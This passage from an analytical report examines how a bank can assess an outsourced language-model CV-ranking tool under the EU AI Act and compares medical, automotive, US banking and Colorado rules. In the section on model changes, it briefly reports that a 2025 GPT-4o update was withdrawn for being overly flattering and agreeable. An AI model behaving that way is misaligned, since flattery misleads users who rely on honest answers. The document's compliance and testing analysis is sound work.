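Only the quality management standard had been published by October, and it covers how the bank should organise its work. The bank most needs guidance on risk management and bias, where facts about the model are hardest to get, but the standards on those subjects are among those running late. Even a published standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission has harmonised it.

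Danish Standards' overview doesn't cover models bought from another company. Another draft standard, prEN 18285, may help. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes it as a framework for conformity assessment that includes the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. If the final text accepts tests run from outside the model as evidence, the bank will know what to do when its supplier won't describe the training data. But standards are voluntary, so they can't oblige a supplier to disclose anything.

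Neither the supplier's documents nor its signature on the Code of Practice creates a presumption that the bank's tool conforms. Recital 41 of the July amendments states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Model providers may rely on the Code to show that they meet their own duties under Article 53. Those duties concern documentation and copyright, so a supplier can fulfil all of them even if its model ranks applicants badly.

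The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also covers more specific presumptions. Under one of these, in Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the particular setting of its use is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires data to suit that setting. The bank can't safely rely on this presumption because, although it can test on its own applications, its supplier trained the model on a wide range of other material.

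### Finding a substitute for a missing fact

The bank can respond to a missing fact by testing the model from outside, adding a safeguard, narrowing the tool's purpose, changing the model or not using the tool. Article 9(5) gives some guidance on the order. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then control any risks it can't eliminate. Warnings and training for users do not replace either step.

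| What the supplier has not disclosed | What the bank can do instead | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which languages the training data cover | Test CVs in every language it accepts | Very little, because the bank needs to know how well the model reads Greek, not why |
| Whether the training data included public CV collections | Test on its own unpublished applications | Nothing important |
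| Known faults | Test unusual layouts, qualifications and careers, and ask other customers | Faults that are rare or that nobody thought to test |
| Whether the written justifications are reliable | Run ablation tests, or stop showing justifications to recruiters | Nothing, if recruiters no longer see them |
| Whether someone has tampered with the model or its training data | Limit what the tool can do, and watch for strange scores | Most of the risk |
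| Where the supplier stores CVs and who can read them | Run an open model on its own servers | Nothing about storage, if the CVs never leave the bank |
| When the model will change | Keep a tested replacement ready | The date |

Testing is a good substitute for missing information about how the model behaves on CVs, but a poor one for information about the supplier's own conduct or plans. The bank should therefore use its bargaining power to get information about storage, security and retirement dates, and more readily accept "not tested" as an answer about error rates that it can measure itself.

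Past applications may not resemble next year's, so the bank may also want to test the tool on new ones. Article 60 allows tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. Schnurr lists the requirements, which include a testing plan, registration, oversight by a market surveillance authority and informed consent from the people involved. Consent is awkward in recruitment because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. The bank could reduce that fear by hiding the test scores from recruiters until they have made their decisions.

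A regulatory sandbox could give the bank the outside opinion that internal control lacks. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, four months before the bank's deadline. The authority writes a report at the end, and under Article 57(7) market surveillance authorities must take the report positively into account. Places will be limited, though, so the bank can't count on getting one.

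Narrowing the purpose works only if the software enforces the limit. If the instructions exclude Greek CVs but the tool scores them anyway, recruiters will use the scores. The bank should make the tool detect Greek CVs and send them to a person, and test how many it misses. It should also check that applicants with Greek CVs don't wait longer than others for an answer.

The bank could narrow the purpose further by having the tool extract only dates and qualifications and leaving scoring and ranking to recruiters. It might then claim the exception for preparatory tasks, in which case the high-risk requirements would not apply. Schnurr notes that the provider makes this classification itself and that an authority can overrule it under Article 80, so much depends on how well the provider has documented its reasons. The claim would be risky for the bank because the exception never covers systems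 that profile people, and an authority might decide that a structured summary of each applicant's career is a profile.

Changing the model resolves some unknowns but introduces others. An open model on the bank's own servers would remove the questions about data storage and model retirement, but it might come with no information about faults. The bank would also have to repeat its tests. Changing the model makes most sense when the bank cannot find the missing information through testing and another supplier will provide it in writing for its own model.

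### When the bank cannot justify the remaining risk

Suppose the tool reads only 60% of Greek CVs correctly, and translating them first raises this to 80%. The tool would still misread 200 of the 1,000 Greek CVs that arrive each year. That is only 1% of the bank's 20,000 applications, but all 200 errors would affect Greek applicants. Recruiters could read the 1,000 CVs themselves in about 100 hours a year, at six minutes each. Since the bank can easily avoid these errors by design, it can't call them an acceptable residual risk.

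The case is harder when the bank can't tell who is affected. Suppose the supplier has never tested whether its model marks down applicants with dyslexia. Few applicants mention dyslexia in a CV, so the bank can't pick out the affected CVs and send them to a recruiter. It asks 100 volunteers with dyslexia for their CVs and finds that the tool scores these CVs eight points lower, on average, than the same CVs after an editor corrects the spelling and layout. An automatic spelling checker recovers only four of the eight points.

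The bank now knows about a risk that the safeguards it has tried can't remove. Neither recruiters nor applicants would notice the missing points. The bank could try another model, or let the tool extract facts without scoring them. If neither works, it should not use the tool for jobs where spelling is unimportant, because the tool would reject people for something irrelevant to the work. For a proofreading job, the bank would at least have an argument for using it, but would still need to check its duties under disability law.

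A deployer can sometimes use a model even when information about it is missing. The bank can't rule out that someone has tampered with the model, but that is true of most software it buys. Without any specific sign of tampering, it can reasonably rely on the supplier's security commitments and its own monitoring. That reliance would no longer be reasonable if the supplier admitted to an unfixed weakness and refused to describe it.

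A company that decides not to use a tool also needs to enforce that decision, because recruiters may paste CVs into a general chatbot instead. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its human resources department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. Schnurr is less certain about the related case of staff who use an assistant to summarise and compare CVs. If Hacker and Holweg are right, a bank that abandoned its tool because evidence was missing could become the provider of a system that nobody had tested.

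### Keeping the assessment valid when the model changes

The bank's evidence concerns one version of the model. The bank can keep using that version through version pinning, which means having its software request a specific dated version instead of the latest one. Pinning only delays change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. It also may not cover the filters and other software around the model, so the bank wants its contract to require notice of changes.

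A supplier's own checks can miss an important change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that its standard evaluations and user trials had looked good. It said some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it had no specific test for this behaviour before release. Users quickly noticed the flattery, but they would have found it much harder to notice a change in how a model scores CVs. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, successive OpenAI models favoured different names.

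Before it adopts a new version, the bank should therefore run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find out whether anything has got worse. It should set the limits before it sees the results. These results are invented:

| Measure | Limit | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs with a misread qualification | At most 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Two-column CVs with a misread date, after conversion | At most 3% | 2.25% | 1.5% |
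| Gap between men and women in paired tests | At most 1 point | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Shortlisted applicants who stay on the shortlist | At least 85% | Not applicable | 78% |

The new version reads CVs better but treats men and women less equally, so the bank should not adopt it as it is. The last row needs human judgment because a better model ought to change some shortlists. Recruiters should read the CVs of people who gained or lost a place and decide whether the changes make sense. The bank would also need a sample of roughly 1,000 pairs of CVs to detect a gap of about two points, like the one GPT-3.5 Turbo had in the audit.

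If the supplier will retire the current version in four weeks, the bank can change its instructions and test again, move to a replacement it has already tested, or go back to reading CVs by hand. It can't keep to its limits and also adopt the new version on schedule. A tested replacement is expensive to maintain, but without one the bank must fix the problem before the supplier retires the current version.

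### When an update requires a new assessment

A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or the assessed purpose. It triggers a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with the same deployer. Schnurr compares the Act's definition with the one in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The guide does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change does not affect.

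Recital 128, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new language model at the centre of a hiring tool seems at least as important as a new operating system. These are the likely answers for the bank:

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier fixes a fault that caused outages, and scores stay the same | No | Neither compliance nor purpose changes |
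| The bank adopts a new version under a plan in its first assessment, and the version stays within every limit | Probably not | The bank planned the change and set limits for it |
| The bank adopts a new version without such a plan, and scores shift between groups | Yes | The change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| The tool starts searching the web for information about applicants | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | The new function brings new risks |
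| The bank makes 12 small changes to its instructions in a year | Unclear | Each may be harmless, but together they could alter the results |

The second row involves some legal risk. Article 43(4) expressly protects changes the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release, which the bank's tool does not. The bank would have to rely on the general definition, which excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. The bank can't foresee how an unreleased model will behave, but it can specify the tests and limits any new version must meet. A plan consisting only of "we may replace the model" would give no assurance about risk, and an authority would be right to reject it.

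Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves room for later updates. He wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. He suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic review of the combined effect of many small changes, though he notes that this would add to the burden. The bank could do such a review once a year by comparing the current tool with the version it first assessed, instead of with last month's.

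For biometric systems assessed under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The bank decides this for its own tool, so it should record its reasons each time, including when it considers a change minor.

An update to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. Another uses this rating to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may work less well because its vendor tested it with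 the old ones. The same could happen if the bank fed its hiring scores into separate software that schedules interviews.

Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify who must tell whom about such changes. The bank therefore has to rely partly on monitoring to detect them. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to the bank. The bank's plan should specify who checks the weekly scores for its saved CVs, how large a change triggers an investigation, and who can switch the tool off.

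### Proposals to share the work

If 500 banks use the same model to rank applicants, each has to discover the same faults. Hacker and Holweg propose what they call federated compliance, in which the model's maker and the company that adapts it share the work. The maker tests the base model with standard benchmarks and documents the known risks. The adapting company tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. The two also test the base and modified models together, and a database records models and their modifications.

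Hacker and Holweg argue on economic grounds that duties should fall on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost. One model provider can fix a fault at its source, while a thousand customers would each have to work around it. This argument is strong for the date fault in two-column CVs but weaker for risks that arise from one bank's instructions or applicants. Hacker and Holweg accept that a model provider generally should not be held responsible for those risks unless, for example, it failed to warn customers about known limitations.

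Joint testing would also help settle disputes. If the base model is still available, the two companies can run the same input through it and the modified version to find where a fault began. Hacker and Holweg suggest that if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer's changes or use.

Hacker and Holweg's rule can be unfair to the customer, because the bank might take the blame for a bias that the model already had and that the standard test was too simple to reveal. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, some models showed a clear racial gap only when the prompt was realistic. Joint tests should therefore include realistic prompts from common uses such as hiring, and the model provider should run them on the base model too.

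Hacker and Holweg also recommend Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. In a common version, a team scores each from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. The bank might give the date fault 7 for severity, 5 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, since recruiters missed most of the planted errors:

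7 × 5 × 8 = 280

If converting the CVs to one column reduced the frequency score to 3, the total would fall to 168. The method helps the bank decide what to fix first, but it can't show that 168 is acceptable. If the supplier has withheld the frequency, the score for it is a guess.

The Commission uses computing power to decide when a customer becomes the provider of a modified model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, it expects few companies to reach its thresholds. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risk. They give the example of further training on hate speech, which could make a model far more dangerous. Their test would catch more of these cases, but a company would find the result harder to predict than under a test based on computing power alone, which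 it can measure.

This dispute has little effect on the bank, because it trains nothing and already has the duties of a system provider. If it later trained the model on its past hiring decisions, the model could learn the recruiters' prejudices even if the training used little computing power. The bank would have to address those prejudices under Articles 9 and 10 whether or not it also became a model provider.

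An earlier proposal, *Compliance Cards* (2024), would automate part of the work by attaching software-readable information to each model or dataset, so that a company choosing components could quickly see how each would affect its compliance. This could save the bank from requesting documents from ten suppliers and then learning that eight exclude use in hiring. But if the cards include no test on Greek CVs, software can't calculate how often a tool misreads them, and a quick "compliant" result might discourage the bank from running that test itself.

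Critics of heavier duties can fairly ask who would pay for joint tests, and Schnurr's worry that suppliers might withdraw from high-risk uses applies here too. If the supplier ran a single test of CV ranking on every new version, it would cost less than a separate test for each customer. The 500 banks would then test only their own instructions, languages and applicants. The banks would have to agree on the test set and keep it out of the supplier's training data, perhaps by having an outside laboratory hold it.

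Small firms would gain most from such a test. Hacker and Holweg would also let them use simpler compliance procedures but keep them liable for harm. A recruitment firm with 12 employees could then file a short assessment, as the Act already allows with its simplified documentation form, but an applicant whom its tool had wrongly rejected could still bring a claim. The firm would have less paperwork but would still need the test results in court.

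## How other laws and industries treat components the buyer cannot inspect

Other industries had the bank's problem long before language models. Makers of medical devices and cars build products around other companies' software and chips, and lenders buy credit models whose vendors keep the formula secret. Four sets of rules answer the same three questions differently:

| | What must the supplier disclose? | What must the buyer do if the supplier is silent? | Who judges the result? |
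|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (IEC 62304 and the FDA) | Nothing, but the device maker must review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes | Control the risk with its own tests and safeguards, or choose another component | The device maker, then usually a regulator |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | The assumptions about use on which the part's safety depends | Qualify the part itself, or choose another | The company that builds the part into a system, with a more independent assessor for more dangerous functions |
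| US banks (guidance of April 2026) | Nothing | Test the model from outside, watch its results, and correct or limit it | The bank's own validators, then its supervisor |
| Colorado (law due to start in January 2027) | Documentation for the companies that use its tool | Very little beyond passing on what it received | The state attorney general |

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 is a 2006 international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304* describes it as a benchmark that companies can use to comply with regulators' requirements. Its category "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose language model appears to qualify as SOUP.

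Suppose a company makes an app that calculates insulin doses, and the app uses a free software library to read blood glucose values. The company records the library's name and version, states what the app needs the library to do, and works out how a fault in it could hurt a patient. It then reads the library's list of known bugs, called an anomaly list. The list might show that this version ignores decimal commas and reads "5,5" as 55, which could lead to a dangerous overdose for an Italian patient. To prevent this, the company can convert commas to points, reject implausibly high values or use another library.

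According to OpenRegulatory's template *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, every medical device maker must identify its SOUP. The other SOUP requirements apply only in safety classes B and C, where a software failure could injure someone. MedDeviceGuide explains that the maker must specify what its device needs from the component, rather than what the component does in general, and must review known bugs against the device's intended use. For example, a bug in handling decimal commas would be harmless in an app that handles only whole numbers.

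The standard binds the device maker, so it doesn't require suppliers to publish anything. If a supplier publishes no anomaly list, the maker has none to review but must still control the hazard. A post on Atlassian's question-and-answer site suggests treating a missing list as a possible sign of an immature supplier. Open-source projects usually have a public issue tracker that can serve as the list. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive, so a device maker using a language model would have much less to read.

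For the riskiest devices, existing US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on off-the-shelf software recommends auditing the supplier's development methods. It warns that the software may be unsuitable if an audit is impossible and the risk stays high after safeguards.

### The FDA's ideas for foundation models

The FDA has not yet decided how to treat devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, doesn't set evidence requirements, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

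Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) states that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, and that testing the foundation model alone is not enough. It describes a process that would start with benchmarks for the device's safety and clinical skill and continue under realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but its answers don't affect patients' care.

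The paper also suggests that the developer of a foundation model could send the FDA a confidential "master file" about the model. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known limitations, failure modes, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application, and the FDA's reviewers would then read information that the device maker can't get. Submitting the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use.

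This kind of disclosure to an authority would leave the bank with almost nothing for its technical file. It makes more sense for medical devices, because the information reaches the FDA reviewers who decide whether the device maker may sell its product. But a device maker that doesn't know the model confuses two drug names can't design a safeguard, and it may learn of the fault only when the FDA asks for another test.

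Developers might not submit these files, since submission would be voluntary. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's reference to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". One file could serve 50 device makers, which would keep the cost per customer low. But a developer that earns little from medicine may see more risk than reward in describing its model's failures to a regulator.

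The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and evaluate updates by the model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the device maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain planned changes in advance, so the maker can introduce them without a new application. The bank's plan for new model versions is similar, except that no authority approves it. Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify beforehand.

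Another question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. But some patients will already have been exposed to those failures. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

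There are few precedents. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. The model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the treatment. MedTech Dive, however, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The reports may differ because UpDoc's product was not yet on sale, or because the fixed protocol determines the treatment.

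The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety because, the groups say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers, opposes broad claims of "competency" and asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). If the FDA took the Chamber's advice, device makers would need much the same evidence as the bank about where the system works reliably, where it doesn't, and which safeguards it needs.

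### A car part designed before the car

Chipmakers often design a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker can't analyse the dangers of, say, a braking system that doesn't exist yet, so it makes assumptions about the system and designs the part to be safe if those assumptions hold.

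Suppose a chipmaker assumes that its chip must meet the standard's strictest safety level, will stay below 125°C, and will be restarted by a separate circuit within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. The chipmaker lists these assumptions in a safety manual and provides evidence that the chip is safe under them. The integrator, the company that builds the braking system, must check each assumption against its own design. If its restart circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the chipmaker's evidence does not cover this braking system. The integrator can install a faster circuit, ask for a different chip, or show that the brakes are still safe with the longer delay.

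An integrator can't rely on a chipmaker's safety work if the chipmaker doesn't state its assumptions. ISO 26262 lets companies qualify some existing components by testing them against the requirements of the planned use, or rely on a long, well-documented service record. Both take a lot of work, so a chipmaker that wants to sell to the car industry has a commercial reason to write the manual.

The integrator judges whether the assumptions hold. For the most dangerous functions, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, but may be employed by the same company. This is a weaker check than an outside body would provide, but the AI Act's internal control procedure doesn't require even this much independence.

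### Vendor models in banks

Under guidance issued in 2011, US banking supervisors used to expect banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed their models, test results, and a clear statement of each model's limitations and of where its use could be problematic. If a vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on testing the model from the outside. Banks also needed a plan in case a vendor withdrew its model.

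Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still applies its principles when a vendor withholds its code, data or methodology. Sound practice is for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its staff or outsiders validate the model, and compare predictions with actual outcomes. But the section on vendors no longer includes an instruction to require a statement of limitations, so a bank that wants one has to negotiate for it.

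Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for credit. If a model with a secret formula predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 300 do, the bank knows the model underestimates risk. Without seeing the formula, the bank can raise the predictions by half, a correction the guidance calls an overlay. If the bank urgently needs a model before anyone has finished validating it, the guidance suggests telling the people concerned about its limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use.

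A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to decide which controls such tools need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the exclusion does not exempt these tools from supervisors' general expectations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. For now, US banks have more detailed advice on conventional credit models than on language models, which are harder to understand.

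The guidance is also weak for the models it does cover. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A hiring model that wrongly rejected 200 applicants a year might cost the bank very little, so even a careful bank could rank it as a minor risk.

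### What Colorado required and what is left

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to requiring what the bank wants from its supplier. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Deployers would have had to assess each system's impact, and developers would have had to give them the documentation to do so. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists what developers would have had to disclose: foreseeable uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, summaries of training data, known discrimination risks and the system's limitations. Those disclosures would have covered at least part of the first four items in the bank's request.

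None of them ever applied, because Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the Act on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to start. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. So in December 2026, developers have no duties to deployers under either law.

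The table draws on Lowenstein Sandler, Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*:

| | 2024 Act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | A substantial factor in an important decision | Materially influences such a decision |
| Developer's documentation | The full list above | A narrower duty, which concerns intended uses, limitations and risk mitigation |
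| Newly discovered discrimination risks | Developer tells deployers and the attorney general within 90 days | No such duty |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | On developers and deployers | Removed |
| Liability | Joint and several, so either company could owe the full amount | In proportion to fault, and developers answer only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract |

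The legislators dropped the impact assessment, which was the main reason for giving deployers such full documentation. The remaining duty still goes further than California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which, according to DLA Piper, place no similar obligation on developers.

The new law focuses more on the people affected. DLA Piper describes a right to meaningful human review of an adverse outcome. A rejected applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. But Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the deployer owes these details only "to the extent received from the developer", so the applicant may never learn what the developer leaves out. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, applicants can't enforce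 the law themselves; only the attorney general can, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The liability rule gives Colorado employers the same reason as the bank to get the intended use in writing. A model provider that neither marketed its model for hiring nor agreed to that use could argue that it is not liable for what happens when an employer uses the model that way.

### What could carry over to language models

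The car industry's list of assumptions is probably the most useful model for the bank. A model provider can't study every customer's needs, but a chipmaker doesn't study every car either. It states once what it has assumed, and every customer checks the list against its own product. In this invented example, a model provider has published its assumptions about tools that read CVs:

| Provider's assumption | What the bank finds | What the bank does |
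|---|---|---|
| Documents are in English, French, German or Italian | 5% of CVs are in Greek | Sends Greek CVs to a recruiter |
| Text arrives in reading order | Its PDF reader jumbles some two-column pages | Converts them to one column first |
| A person reviews every output before it affects anyone | Recruiters rarely read past the 50th applicant | Adds random checks lower down, and tests whether they catch errors |
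| No document exceeds 50,000 words | The longest CV has 6,000 | Nothing |

The provider could write this list without running any new tests or revealing how it trained the model. But it could also abuse the list by including assumptions that almost no customer would meet, such as that an expert checks every word the model produces, and then blaming the customer for any failure. A small recruitment firm, unlike a carmaker, can't easily refuse such conditions. An authority or standards body could help by setting out which assumptions are reasonable for common uses.

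Anomaly lists would also work for foundation models if providers published them for each version. Each entry would need to include the conditions that trigger the failure and how often it occurs, as in the bank's own failure records. Providers could also add the early warning from Colorado's 2024 Act, though its 90-day deadline could leave deployers using a discriminatory tool for a long time.

A confidential master file would suit only systems that an outsider assesses. The maker of software that infers emotions could use one with its notified body, provided the model's developer agreed. The independent assessor in ISO 26262 would suit the bank's hiring tool better. The bank could let someone outside the hiring project examine the file and give that person the authority to delay the launch. US banking guidance similarly calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence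 and standing to get a model changed.

### Where the comparison fails

These methods work best when a component has a limited range of inputs. A tester can try all 1,024 ways of filling in a form with ten yes-or-no questions. A 500-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2,000 possible versions, and although nearly all are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to test. A chip that works at 20°C and at 125°C will probably also work at 70°C, but a language model may read one CV correctly and fail on a near copy. Checking that a CV is in Italian therefore gives the bank much less assurance than checking a temperature gives a carmaker.

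Frequent updates cause a different problem. Chipmakers often supply the same part to carmakers for ten years or more, while a model provider may retire a version after a year or two. An anomaly list applies to one version, and the list for a new version starts almost empty because few people have used it. A buyer could easily mistake a short list for a sign of quality. If borrowers typically take 18 months to default, a lender may find out how well a model predicted defaults only after the supplier has replaced it. To detect changes that a supplier doesn't announce, Innolitics has proposed a nightly test similar to the bank's weekly test on saved CVs.

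The hardest difference to deal with is that a language model has no fixed specification. If a library is documented as reading decimal commas and it doesn't, everyone can agree it is a bug. The bank's supplier has never promised that its model will read dates in two-column CVs, so the supplier can call a 12% error rate a normal limitation. Lenz finds the same gap in the FDA's discussion paper. Device makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from the device's design requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose answers vary.

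IEC 62304 partly solves this problem by requiring the buyer to specify what it needs from the component. It also defines an anomaly broadly enough to include behaviour that departs from what people expect from experience, even if no document rules it out. The bank can therefore make its own 3% limit on misread dates in two-column CVs a requirement, and treat a higher error rate as a failure.

A repair to a model is also less final than a repair to ordinary software, because retraining the model to fix one fault can worsen another. The bank therefore has to repeat its regression tests after retraining. Unless the contract includes the 3% limit, the bank could prove that the model fails this requirement and still have no claim against the supplier.
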